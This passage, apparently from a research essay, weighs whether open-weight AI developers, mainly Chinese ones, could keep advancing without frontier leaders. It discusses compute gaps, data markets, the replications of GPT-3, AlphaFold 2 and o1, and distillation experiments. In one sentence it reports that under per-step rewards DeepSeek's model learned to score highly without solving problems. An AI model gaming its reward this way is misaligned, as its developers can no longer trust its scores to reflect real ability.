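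If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and already uses Transformers is behind by only a factor of ten. It has more trouble discovering new methods, because an idea that helps only in large runs looks weak in a small test, and a developer without the compute for a large run may drop it. Leaders are more likely to find such ideas, and followers can then adopt them with little research of their own. If the leaders stopped, followers could still benefit from everything the leaders had already found, because known methods would keep giving larger gains as the followers' compute grew, but they would be in a worse position to find another advance like the Transformer.

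*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more encouraging for followers. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax's $141 million would rent between 5,000 and 11,000 H100s for a year, roughly a thousand times the eight-chip limit. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles each year, but the compute used in Chinese training runs grew faster than that up to 2025.

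However, Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much they contribute. Half of the innovations on a list could take little compute to find but account for little of the gain. The two studies are consistent if followers can find most of the small improvements alone but have more difficulty finding the rare large ones.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models smaller developers that catch up because hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. Catching up would slow substantially if leaders kept their improvements secret, but it would still happen in the long run as long as some progress remained public.

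Data may matter more than algorithms, and much of the best data work is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of openly published model recipes and text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

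A follower can therefore download most of what this experiment measured. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. They also think newer recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small tests can't detect. Most of their collections are subsets of the same web scrape, so the gains from better selection must eventually run out.

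### Experts, environments and usage data

The data developers need after pretraining is harder to download. Leading American companies pay specialists to solve problems and write out their reasoning, and they buy or build RL environments. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Beren Millidge, a Zyphra researcher who thinks distillation is a minor cause of Chinese progress, says Chinese developers could get data by hiring experts at home but use models' answers instead because they are cheaper.

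It seems doubtful that followers can buy the data they need at present. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, found no full data industry in China and no equivalent of Surge or its rivals. One team had tried Chinese vendors but gave up because the quality was poor. The newsletter nevertheless calls the problem far easier than making advanced chips, since the business needs little capital and suppliers would appear if developers paid for them. That supports Millidge's view over a year or more, but not over a few months.

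The evidence on price is better. Counterpoint Research reports that Thinking Machines, an American company with access to the American data industry, used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its open model Inkling. A shortage of local experts can't explain that choice. Similarly, after OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it turned to models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot may have been choosing the cheapest source, but its behavior is equally consistent with having no good alternative at home. Inkling also shows that a follower cut off from the leaders could still learn from other open models.

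Paying for experts would strain the smaller companies. The leaders' data budgets are larger than the combined revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Skilled labour is cheaper in China, so these three companies' money would go further, but they would still have to choose between paying experts and buying chips.

Large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance can also draw on data from their own products. Interconnected argues that this is why Anthropic has accused independent companies, but not these four, of large-scale distillation. The absence of an accusation is weak evidence that they don't distil, and shopping or video data can't easily replace the written reasoning that developers want from a stronger model. ByteDance will be the better test of whether a large company can keep up without distilling. Its executives have told staff that it doesn't distil, 虎嗅网 reports,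 and it is aiming for models of five to ten trillion parameters. If it succeeds, others with similar resources probably could too.

RL environments depend least on the leaders. A developer has to build or buy them, then run the training on its own chips. Epoch AI expects compute-poor developers to do this work themselves even if they distil heavily. Building environments takes programmers' time and a reliable way to check answers, and neither has to come from a leader.

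### What growth these inputs would buy

One can estimate *g* roughly by assuming that capability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If the leader's compute grows 4.8-fold a year, the pre-2025 rate outside China, and its software improves threefold to tenfold a year, its effective compute grows 14-fold to 48-fold a year.

At those rates, a tenfold gap in compute equals seven to ten months of the leader's progress. Open models lag by about four months, so they must be making up a factor of three or four of that gap through some mix of distillation, better software and a larger share of compute for training. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess that efficiency narrows the gap several times without closing it, but it doesn't show which of these is responsible.

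The follower's own rate, *g*, depends on what it would keep without the leader. The table gives *g* as a fraction of the leader's speed, so 1 would mean keeping pace.

| The follower's own inputs | Software improves 3× a year at the leader | Software improves 10× a year at the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.9× a year, no new software | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Compute grows 2× a year, no new software | 0.26 | 0.18 |
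| Compute grows 2.9× a year, software improves at half the leader's speed | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Compute stays fixed, software improves at half the leader's speed | 0.21 | 0.30 |

These values run from about 0.2 to 0.6, which covers most of the range between case A's follower, which mostly copies (0.2), and case B's, which mostly innovates (0.7). No evidence on compute puts a follower near 0 while its compute keeps growing, and none puts it near 1. The half speed assumed for software is a guess. Barnett's count of innovations that needed little compute and the public text collections suggest it could be higher, while the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found suggests it could be lower.

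If the leaders stopped, followers would still advance some way through compute growth alone. To close a four-month lag, a follower needs 2.4 to 3.6 times its current effective compute. With no new software and nothing more to copy, that takes 10 to 15 months if its compute grows 2.9-fold a year, and 15 to 22 months if it only doubles each year.

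## Where the methods behind open models came from

Without frontier leaders, followers' rate of progress would depend heavily on how quickly they found better methods, and spending figures don't show that. Accounts of particular replications are more useful because they record what the follower knew at the start, what it tried and how long it took. The three most informative accounts cover replications of OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1.

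### GPT-3 and the effect of publicity

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread in a set of 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication, took 23 months, and researchers needed Meta's approval to download it. In November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody offered a model clearly better than GPT-3 for immediate download.

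Compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models at that scale. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Better chips explain part of the difference, and methods and software that other researchers had published in the meantime explain most of the rest. Data and algorithms were rarely obstacles, since the data cost little and most of the ideas were public.

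Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but they seem not to have known that a model like GPT-3 would be useful or that scaling it up would bring predictable gains. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped rivals up, ahead of donated compute and free training software.

A rival's success can change a company's decision even if the company learns nothing about technique. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would be worth $150 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance expects $30 million back and doesn't start. Once a competitor has done it, the company might put the chance at 90%, expect $135 million and start. Such proof of possibility matters most when the project is expensive and the outcome uncertain.

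Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months longer to reach the same capability or discover the same laws, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is a judgement based on some evidence. Trends in training compute and one researcher's impression suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early. A DeepMind researcher told him that the Gopher team had begun scaling up before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier also thinks rivals moved more slowly because OpenAI delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine.

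The six-month estimate is for the next developer to get there, probably Google or DeepMind, which were both leaders themselves. If all three companies had held back, the wait would have depended on developers with less money and experience, and the estimate doesn't cover them.

### AlphaFold 2 and a partial description

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in December 2020 at CASP14, a conference where research groups compare blind predictions of proteins' shapes from their amino-acid sequences, and published the full method only the following July. In between, other groups had a talk to work from. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things that DeepMind had disclosed:

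- The network starts from raw alignments of related protein sequences instead of statistics computed from them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer, to link distant parts of the protein.
- It passes information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids.
- It then refines the positions of the atoms directly.
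- Training adjusts the whole system at once, from the final structure back to the input.

They did not know the exact architecture, the errors that training penalised or the training techniques, according to Epoch AI.

Baek and colleagues tried many ways of connecting these parts. Their two-track network did considerably better than trRosetta, their group's earlier system. They then improved it further by adding a third track of their own, which works on the atoms' coordinates from the start. The resulting system, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous public test of prediction servers on 15 May 2021, less than six months after DeepMind's talk, and beat every other server over the first five weeks.

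RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, its predictions scored about 80 on average and AlphaFold 2's about 90, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a chart, estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute. Baek and colleagues name limited hardware as one possible reason for the gap. DeepMind also ran several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took minutes.

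This case separates the effect of ideas from the effect of outputs better than most. DeepMind hadn't released AlphaFold 2, so no other group could use it to generate training data. Another group still got most of the way to matching it with five sentences' worth of design information and the knowledge that it worked. But that group had come second at CASP14 and had years of experience with the problem, and a less expert group would have learned much less from the same talk. The group's three-track network also shows that copying can lead to something new.

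### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering and tend to score higher when they spend longer on them. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more of this training. It didn't publish the full training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1's release and released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1.

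DeepSeek already had its training algorithm. In February, seven months before o1, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and a score *r* goes to every attempt. GRPO then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the rest less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move the model. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

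GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The older method usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to score. GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute. Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose modestly, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

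DeepSeek used the same algorithm, GRPO, much more boldly to train R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied it to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, straight after pretraining and without any worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a rule or a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between two markers. It deliberately gave no instructions on how to reason. Over thousands of training steps, the share of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

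R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To address this in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand worked solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with more supervised fine-tuning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes this sequence. DeepSeek compared R1-Zero and R1 with the September and December 2024 versions of o1.

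| Test | o1, September | R1-Zero | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 71.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,843 | 1,444 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, roughly matched it in programming, and lagged in science. On a test of factual knowledge, it scored 30% against o1's 47%. SemiAnalysis, which combined several tests from the period, finds that no open model closed the gap with the first o1 until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1's release.

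#### How much of this was DeepSeek's own

The algorithm was DeepSeek's, and so was most of the training material. The roughly 80,000 reasoning problems were mathematics questions with known answers, programming contest problems with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, which a developer can collect without access to anybody's model. The worked solutions that R1 started from came from R1-Zero, which answered thousands of questions many times. DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the others to match, and people checked the results.

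OpenAI gave a different account at the time. According to David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, the company had "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled its models, though Fortune (2025) notes that Sacks gave no details. V3 may well have trained on some text from OpenAI's models, if only through web pages. But this could hardly explain the jump from 15.6% to 71.0%, which happened during reinforcement learning on V3, after pretraining had ended.

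Still, o1 helped DeepSeek a lot. DeepSeek credits it as the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* lists several approaches researchers had already tried, including earlier forms of reinforcement learning, and says none had reached o1's general level. It reports nearly all its results beside o1's. DeepSeek knew what level to aim for, knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning would reach it, and could use test scores to tell when it had succeeded.

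DeepSeek did not know which method would produce a reasoning model, and some of the public hints were misleading. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had published work on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, not just for the final answer. SemiAnalysis counts that paper among the early signs that OpenAI was working towards reasoning models. When DeepSeek tried this approach, it found that steps are hard to separate and hard to check automatically, and that the model learned to get high scores without solving the problem. DeepSeek also tried tree search, the technique behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, in which the system explores many partial answers and a second model estimates which look promising. Language offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough second model. In the end, the simplest method worked, without step-by-step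 rewards or tree search. Moonshot AI matched o1 on several benchmarks in the same month with a similarly simple recipe that also used neither technique.

The argument that DeepSeek needed o1 rests partly on timing. GRPO existed in February 2024, but DeepSeek published no large-scale attempt to use it without worked solutions until OpenAI had shown that a similar method worked. However, the method seems to need a strong starting model, and DeepSeek released V3 only in December 2024, a month before R1. When DeepSeek applied the same training to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, that model solved only 47% of the AIME problems. So DeepSeek may have been waiting for V3 as much as for a signal from OpenAI.

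Other developers were also close to o1's approach. According to SemiAnalysis, every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic either already had most of what it needed or needed very little information beyond the announcement.

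Open reasoning models would therefore probably have appeared without o1, but later. A delay of several months to a year fits the evidence better than no delay or one of many years, though nobody can check this. The range is close to Cottier's for GPT-3, but both estimates rest on similar kinds of judgement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Followers needed OpenAI to risk a large, expensive experiment and then announce that it had worked. They didn't need o1's outputs, at least for the main result, so hiding the model's reasoning while still selling access to it couldn't stop the method from spreading.

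### Methods that open-weight developers contributed

Followers have also produced methods of their own. Three matter most for the cost of training or running large models.

**Multi-head latent attention** came from DeepSeek in 2024. While a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing it. For long texts this record fills much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and recovers what the model needs from it. Epoch AI picks out two examples of good research taste from compute-poor developers, this method and GRPO.

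**Muon** is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Keller Jordan and collaborators published it in late 2024 and tested it mainly on small models. In early 2025 Moonshot worked out how to use it on large language models, where it needed about half the compute of the standard optimiser to reach the same quality. Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with a modified version. The idea came from outside both the leading labs and their followers, and a follower showed publicly that it worked at scale.

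**Kimi Delta Attention**, part of Moonshot's Kimi K3, is one of a newer group of designs that keep a running summary of fixed size and update it as they process text. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows quickly with the length of the text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on a related open model, writes in Interconnects that academics did much of the early work, on a design called Mamba and then on Gated DeltaNet in late 2024. Moonshot developed its own version, which was in a model near the frontier by the middle of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's open Nemotron models have moved to related designs.

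Moonshot says that K3's new architecture, together with better training and data recipes, gets about 2.5 times as much from the same compute as K2 did. K2 came out a year before K3, so this gain can be compared with estimates of the industry's yearly software improvement. On a log scale, Moonshot improved at 83% of the industry's speed if the industry gains threefold a year, and at 40% if it gains tenfold. Assuming that a follower improves its software half as fast as a leader therefore looks reasonable, at least for Moonshot.

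The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own, and it covers general training efficiency, not specific skills. Some of that gain may have come from the leaders, through papers, staff who changed jobs, or data recipes the leaders came up with. But the part whose origin is known came mostly from universities and other open developers, which would still be there if the leaders stopped.

#### Whether the leaders use these methods

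Leaders can copy followers too, but direct evidence is scarce because closed developers say little about their architectures. Jordan later joined OpenAI, which shows that a leader valued his work but not that it trains its models with Muon. The only adoption outsiders can verify is by other open models. Copying therefore looks more one-sided than it probably is, because outsiders can see when an open model adopts a leader's method but usually not when a leader adopts a method from an open model.

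Followers also copy one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* draws on early-2026 conversations with people at AI companies in Beijing, who said that much of the Chinese industry builds on DeepSeek's open models. They said Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 were both built on DeepSeek designs, and one person felt that waiting for DeepSeek's next release could work better than months of in-house experiments. The newsletter presents these claims as unverified and notes evidence against simple copying, such as Moonshot's further pretraining of K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 has since gone well beyond what DeepSeek had published.

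The same people described a market in second-hand training data. An American leader might pay a supplier about $10 million for expert-written examples, with a month or two of exclusive use. Chinese developers could then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, followers can benefit cheaply from the leaders without using their models or methods, but the supply would end if the leaders stopped ordering data. If the leaders paused, followers would still be able to rely on DeepSeek.

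### Catching up and opening new ground

Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July 2026, just after Kimi K3 was announced, that Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following". He sees R1 as a very quick response to a new idea, but he attributes K3 to doing known things well on a larger scale, across data, algorithms, architecture, tools and environments. He thinks training on American models' outputs played at most a small part.

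He based this on the model's scores, its technical description and his meetings with Moonshot's staff. He had no inside record of its training data, so his view on outputs is an informed impression. K3's results make it hard to maintain that followers can only reproduce a leader's model after taking it apart. In July it ranked second on one general index and third on another, ahead of models from several American companies with far more money, including Google and Meta. Those companies had access to everything Moonshot could have learned from OpenAI and Anthropic.

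Epoch AI gives more weight to the leaders' record of major breakthroughs, from scaling laws to reasoning models. SemiAnalysis similarly describes three periods since 2022 in which one leading developer finished some promising research and jumped ahead, and the others worked out what it had done. Anthropic started the latest period with its coding agents.

Both views can be right because they are about different things. Lambert himself says that American companies put much of their effort into large, risky steps, while Chinese companies concentrate on catching up, which costs less. K3 is good evidence that a follower can quickly improve a known kind of model, but it doesn't show who would have come up with the next kind.

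DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, too late to have invented the Transformer or the scaling laws. The two widely recognised new directions since then, reasoning models and coding agents, both came from frontier leaders, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Leaders also had far more compute in both cases, so it is hard to tell whether followers lacked the ideas, the money to test them, or a reason to take the risk when somebody else was about to.

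The last possibility has some support from an earlier sceptic. In *The State of Chinese AI*, written in November 2024, the essayist Gwern Branwen set out a deliberately pessimistic case in which Chinese developers chased Western advances because this was safe and required "no leaps of faith". He suggested asking, six months later, where the research result that everybody was rushing to imitate had come from. Within two months, that result was DeepSeek's R1. He also suggested asking after 18 months whether people were using a Chinese model for their most demanding tasks because it was undeniably better. By May 2026 they generally weren't. R1 complicates both sides' arguments, because the whole field imitated it but it was itself a response to o1.

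### What firms gain from one another's research

Economists have tried to measure how much companies benefit from research that other companies pay for. In one estimate cited by Epoch AI, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The effect is substantial, but Epoch AI doubts it could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

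A rough extrapolation supports the doubt. If the same relation held for large changes, a tenfold increase in other firms' research would multiply a firm's value by 1.6 to 2, and halving that research would lower the value by 13% to 19%. On these figures, a slowdown by the leaders would reduce followers' value noticeably, but by much less than half.

The figures don't transfer easily to AI, though. They describe market value, which depends on profits and competition as well as technical progress, and a rival's advance can cut a firm's sales while improving the firm's methods. They average over industries where companies learn from one another more slowly than AI developers do. The relation also can't hold for a complete stop, because it would imply that every other firm became worthless. Epoch AI adds that companies learn from their neighbours, which favours the leaders clustered around San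 Francisco over followers in China.

### Whether the discoveries would have come anyway

Historians of science have long noticed that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four or more in 34. Merton argued that nearly every discovery would be made independently by more than one person if nothing interfered, and that many appear to have a single discoverer only because other researchers dropped their work once they heard that somebody had finished.

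Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Edison improved a light bulb that others had already developed, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Lemley concludes from surveys of hundreds of important inventions that two or more teams working separately came up with almost every one at about the same time.

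This is the best available base rate for judging whether o1, or something like it, was coming anyway. Merton's point about abandoned work also applies to followers. A Chinese team halfway to a reasoning model in September 2024 would have changed course after OpenAI's announcement, and its model would then have looked like a copy. Histories of who came first therefore understate what followers would have found on their own.

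The comparison calls for caution. "At about the same time" can mean a gap of years in these collections, which matters little in the history of the telephone but is a very long time in AI. The collections also include only discoveries that somebody knows about, and it is easier to list cases with two inventors than to prove that a lone inventor had no possible rival. A weakness of Merton's argument that single discoveries are really interrupted multiple ones is that it is hard to refute with any evidence.

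Cost also matters. Edison's competitors could afford to test filaments, but some AI methods prove useful only in very large training runs, which few companies can afford. Cottier found no significant role for independent discovery in the spread of models like GPT-3, even though the underlying ideas were public and several companies could have acted on them. On the other hand, AI researchers share papers, software and former colleagues more than nineteenth-century inventors did, and growing compute makes the same ideas practical for everybody at once. Both should make simultaneous discovery more common.

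The most serious difficulty with applying the literature on simultaneous invention is that teams who make the same discovery at about the same time usually have similar resources. If OpenAI had not developed the method behind o1, Anthropic and Google were the most likely to have done so. The literature is therefore strong evidence that the field would have lost little time if OpenAI alone had stopped in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leaders stopped, because the next discovery would then have to come from developers with about a tenth of the compute, who have so far had little reason to look for it.

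## Experiments on training a model on a stronger model's outputs

DeepSeek didn't need o1's outputs to build R1, but developers trying to catch up also train on closed models' outputs. The benefit of doing so is easier to measure than that of a published method or a rival's announcement, because researchers can train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs and compare the results.

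### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model in training is the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common form of this training, in which the student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the responses and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. If the teacher is a reasoning model, a response can include a reasoning trace, the steps the model writes out before its final answer.

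Training adjusts the student's weights to lower its total loss over the tokens of the teacher's responses. The loss for each token is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the student assigned to that token given the question and the preceding tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe each step for an open model that they built at Ai2.

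1. They gathered about 2.3 million examples of mathematics, programming, chat and other requests, mostly from public collections.
2. Two open models wrote most of the responses: Alibaba's QwQ-32B for most of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 for most of the chat. For some programming problems they collected up to 16 attempts.
3. They removed unfinished reasoning, code that failed its tests, mentions of other developers, heavy repetition and anything that overlapped with the tests they would later use.
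4. They trained trial models on a small base set plus one category of data at a time, to see whether each category helped.
5. They fine-tuned the model on the final mixture, going through it twice.

The name "distillation" comes from a richer method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. If a teacher would complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, the student learns from all three numbers at once. A developer who buys outputs through an interface sees one word each time, usually Canberra, and would have to ask many times to find out that Sydney is the most likely mistake. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method isn't possible through these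 interfaces because they don't show the probabilities. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers do today.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training a student on a stronger model's sampled outputs pushes it in the same direction, on average, as training on the stronger model's full output distribution would. Training on samples is noisier.

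### DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher

In 2023, researchers at Berkeley concluded that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had picked up its style but little of its ability. Student models could later learn much more from reasoning traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the outputs of its own R1 model, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
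|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than those in AIME, but only about a third of R1's score on AIME. It had learned little that helped on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would get 25%.

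Epoch AI estimates that distillation let these models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. It distrusts these figures because they differ so much between tests, and because developers can tune a distilled model to a few benchmarks. For a broader comparison, it looks at OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger ones, yet people comparing pairs of answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are worse at recalling facts, however. Epoch AI bases its guess that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold largely on evidence like this.

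These comparisons don't show how the students would have done without a teacher, but the 32B Qwen model's score after RL alone provides an estimate for one size. It scored 47% on AIME, while the student that learned from R1 scored 72.6%, about 25 points higher. That teacher was DeepSeek's own model, though, so no American developer had to supply it.

The advantage of distillation also depends on how good the reinforcement learning (RL) is. Javaheri and colleagues tested three published versions of Qwen2.5-32B on easier math problems. The version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%, compared with 93.6% for one trained with a strong RL recipe and 85.1% for one trained with a weaker recipe. Good RL was therefore a full substitute for the teacher on problems of that difficulty.

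### Claude, GPT and Gemini as teachers

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used commercial American models as teachers. They trained the student, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion parameters), on about 5,000 problems each from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. For comparison, they trained another copy on the questions and final answers alone. In their main experiments, the same student learned instead from a small open model, the 7B Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

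| What Llama-3.2-3B trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Open 7B model | about 57% | 15.2% |

On GSM8K, the student model's score rose from 3% to over 50%. On MATH, training on the commercial teachers' outputs raised the score only one to five points above training on the answers alone. Allouah and colleagues conclude that these models' outputs contain a lot that a student can reuse, and the GSM8K result supports this.

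The last row, though, shows that the student didn't need a frontier model, since it learned about as much from the open 7B model as from any of the three commercial ones. This suggests that a student this small can't learn most of what a stronger teacher could offer. Javaheri and colleagues trained the same Llama model by reinforcement learning (RL) alone, without a teacher, and it reached 40.7% on GSM8K and 14.8% on 500 problems from MATH. The two groups used different training questions and scoring, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, RL alone produced roughly three quarters of the gain from training on a teacher's outputs on GSM8K, and about all of it on MATH.

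Much of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning to write out the working before answering. The copy trained only on final answers had no examples of this.

### Olmo 3's sixfold saving

Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues report that its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size on several benchmarks, and treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

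The improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, beat Qwen 3 32B on seven of 16 tests, so "outperforming" overstates the difference between them. It scored 78.1% against Qwen's 70.9% on the 2025 AIME and was far better at following precise instructions, but it was about ten points behind on GPQA and seven behind on a programming test.

Distillation may well account for much less than a factor of six. Ettinger and colleagues also improved how they selected and mixed pretraining text. They believe the Qwen 3 models were also distilled, from Alibaba's largest model, in which case both sides of the comparison had a teacher. Token counts also exclude the compute used to generate the teaching data. Training Olmo 3 32B took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. Lambert, who worked on it, writes in Interconnects that the team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data, though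 on other machines.

Olmo 3 also shows the limits of imitation. After fine-tuning on the teachers' responses, the model scored 73.5% on the 2024 AIME. Adding more traces, from Qwen 3 32B, made it worse. The same traces helped when the team paired each one with a worse answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two, which raised the score to 76.0%. Extended RL then raised it to 80.6%. On a test of following precise instructions, the score rose from 37.0% after imitation to 68.1% at the end, and nearly all of that gain came during RL. The team stopped training for lack of compute while the model was still improving.

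### The cold start

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the compute. The Olmo 3 team used about five times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the weights for the 32B model, and about 14 times as much for the 7B model. A follower needs this compute for RL however good its teacher was.

A teacher is most useful before RL starts, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose a model solves some problem once in a thousand tries. A group of 16 attempts then contains a success with probability

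1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

and almost all the compute is wasted. If a teacher's examples raise the success rate to 5%, the figure becomes 56%, and RL can do the rest. This is the cold-start problem, and compute can also solve it. A developer without a teacher could generate 1,000 attempts and would find at least one success 63% of the time, but at about 60 times the compute per problem.

Compute is a poor substitute for a stronger model's outputs on long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million tries. At 80% per step, it succeeds 1.2% of the time. A developer without a stronger model to train on would have to start with shorter tasks and work up.

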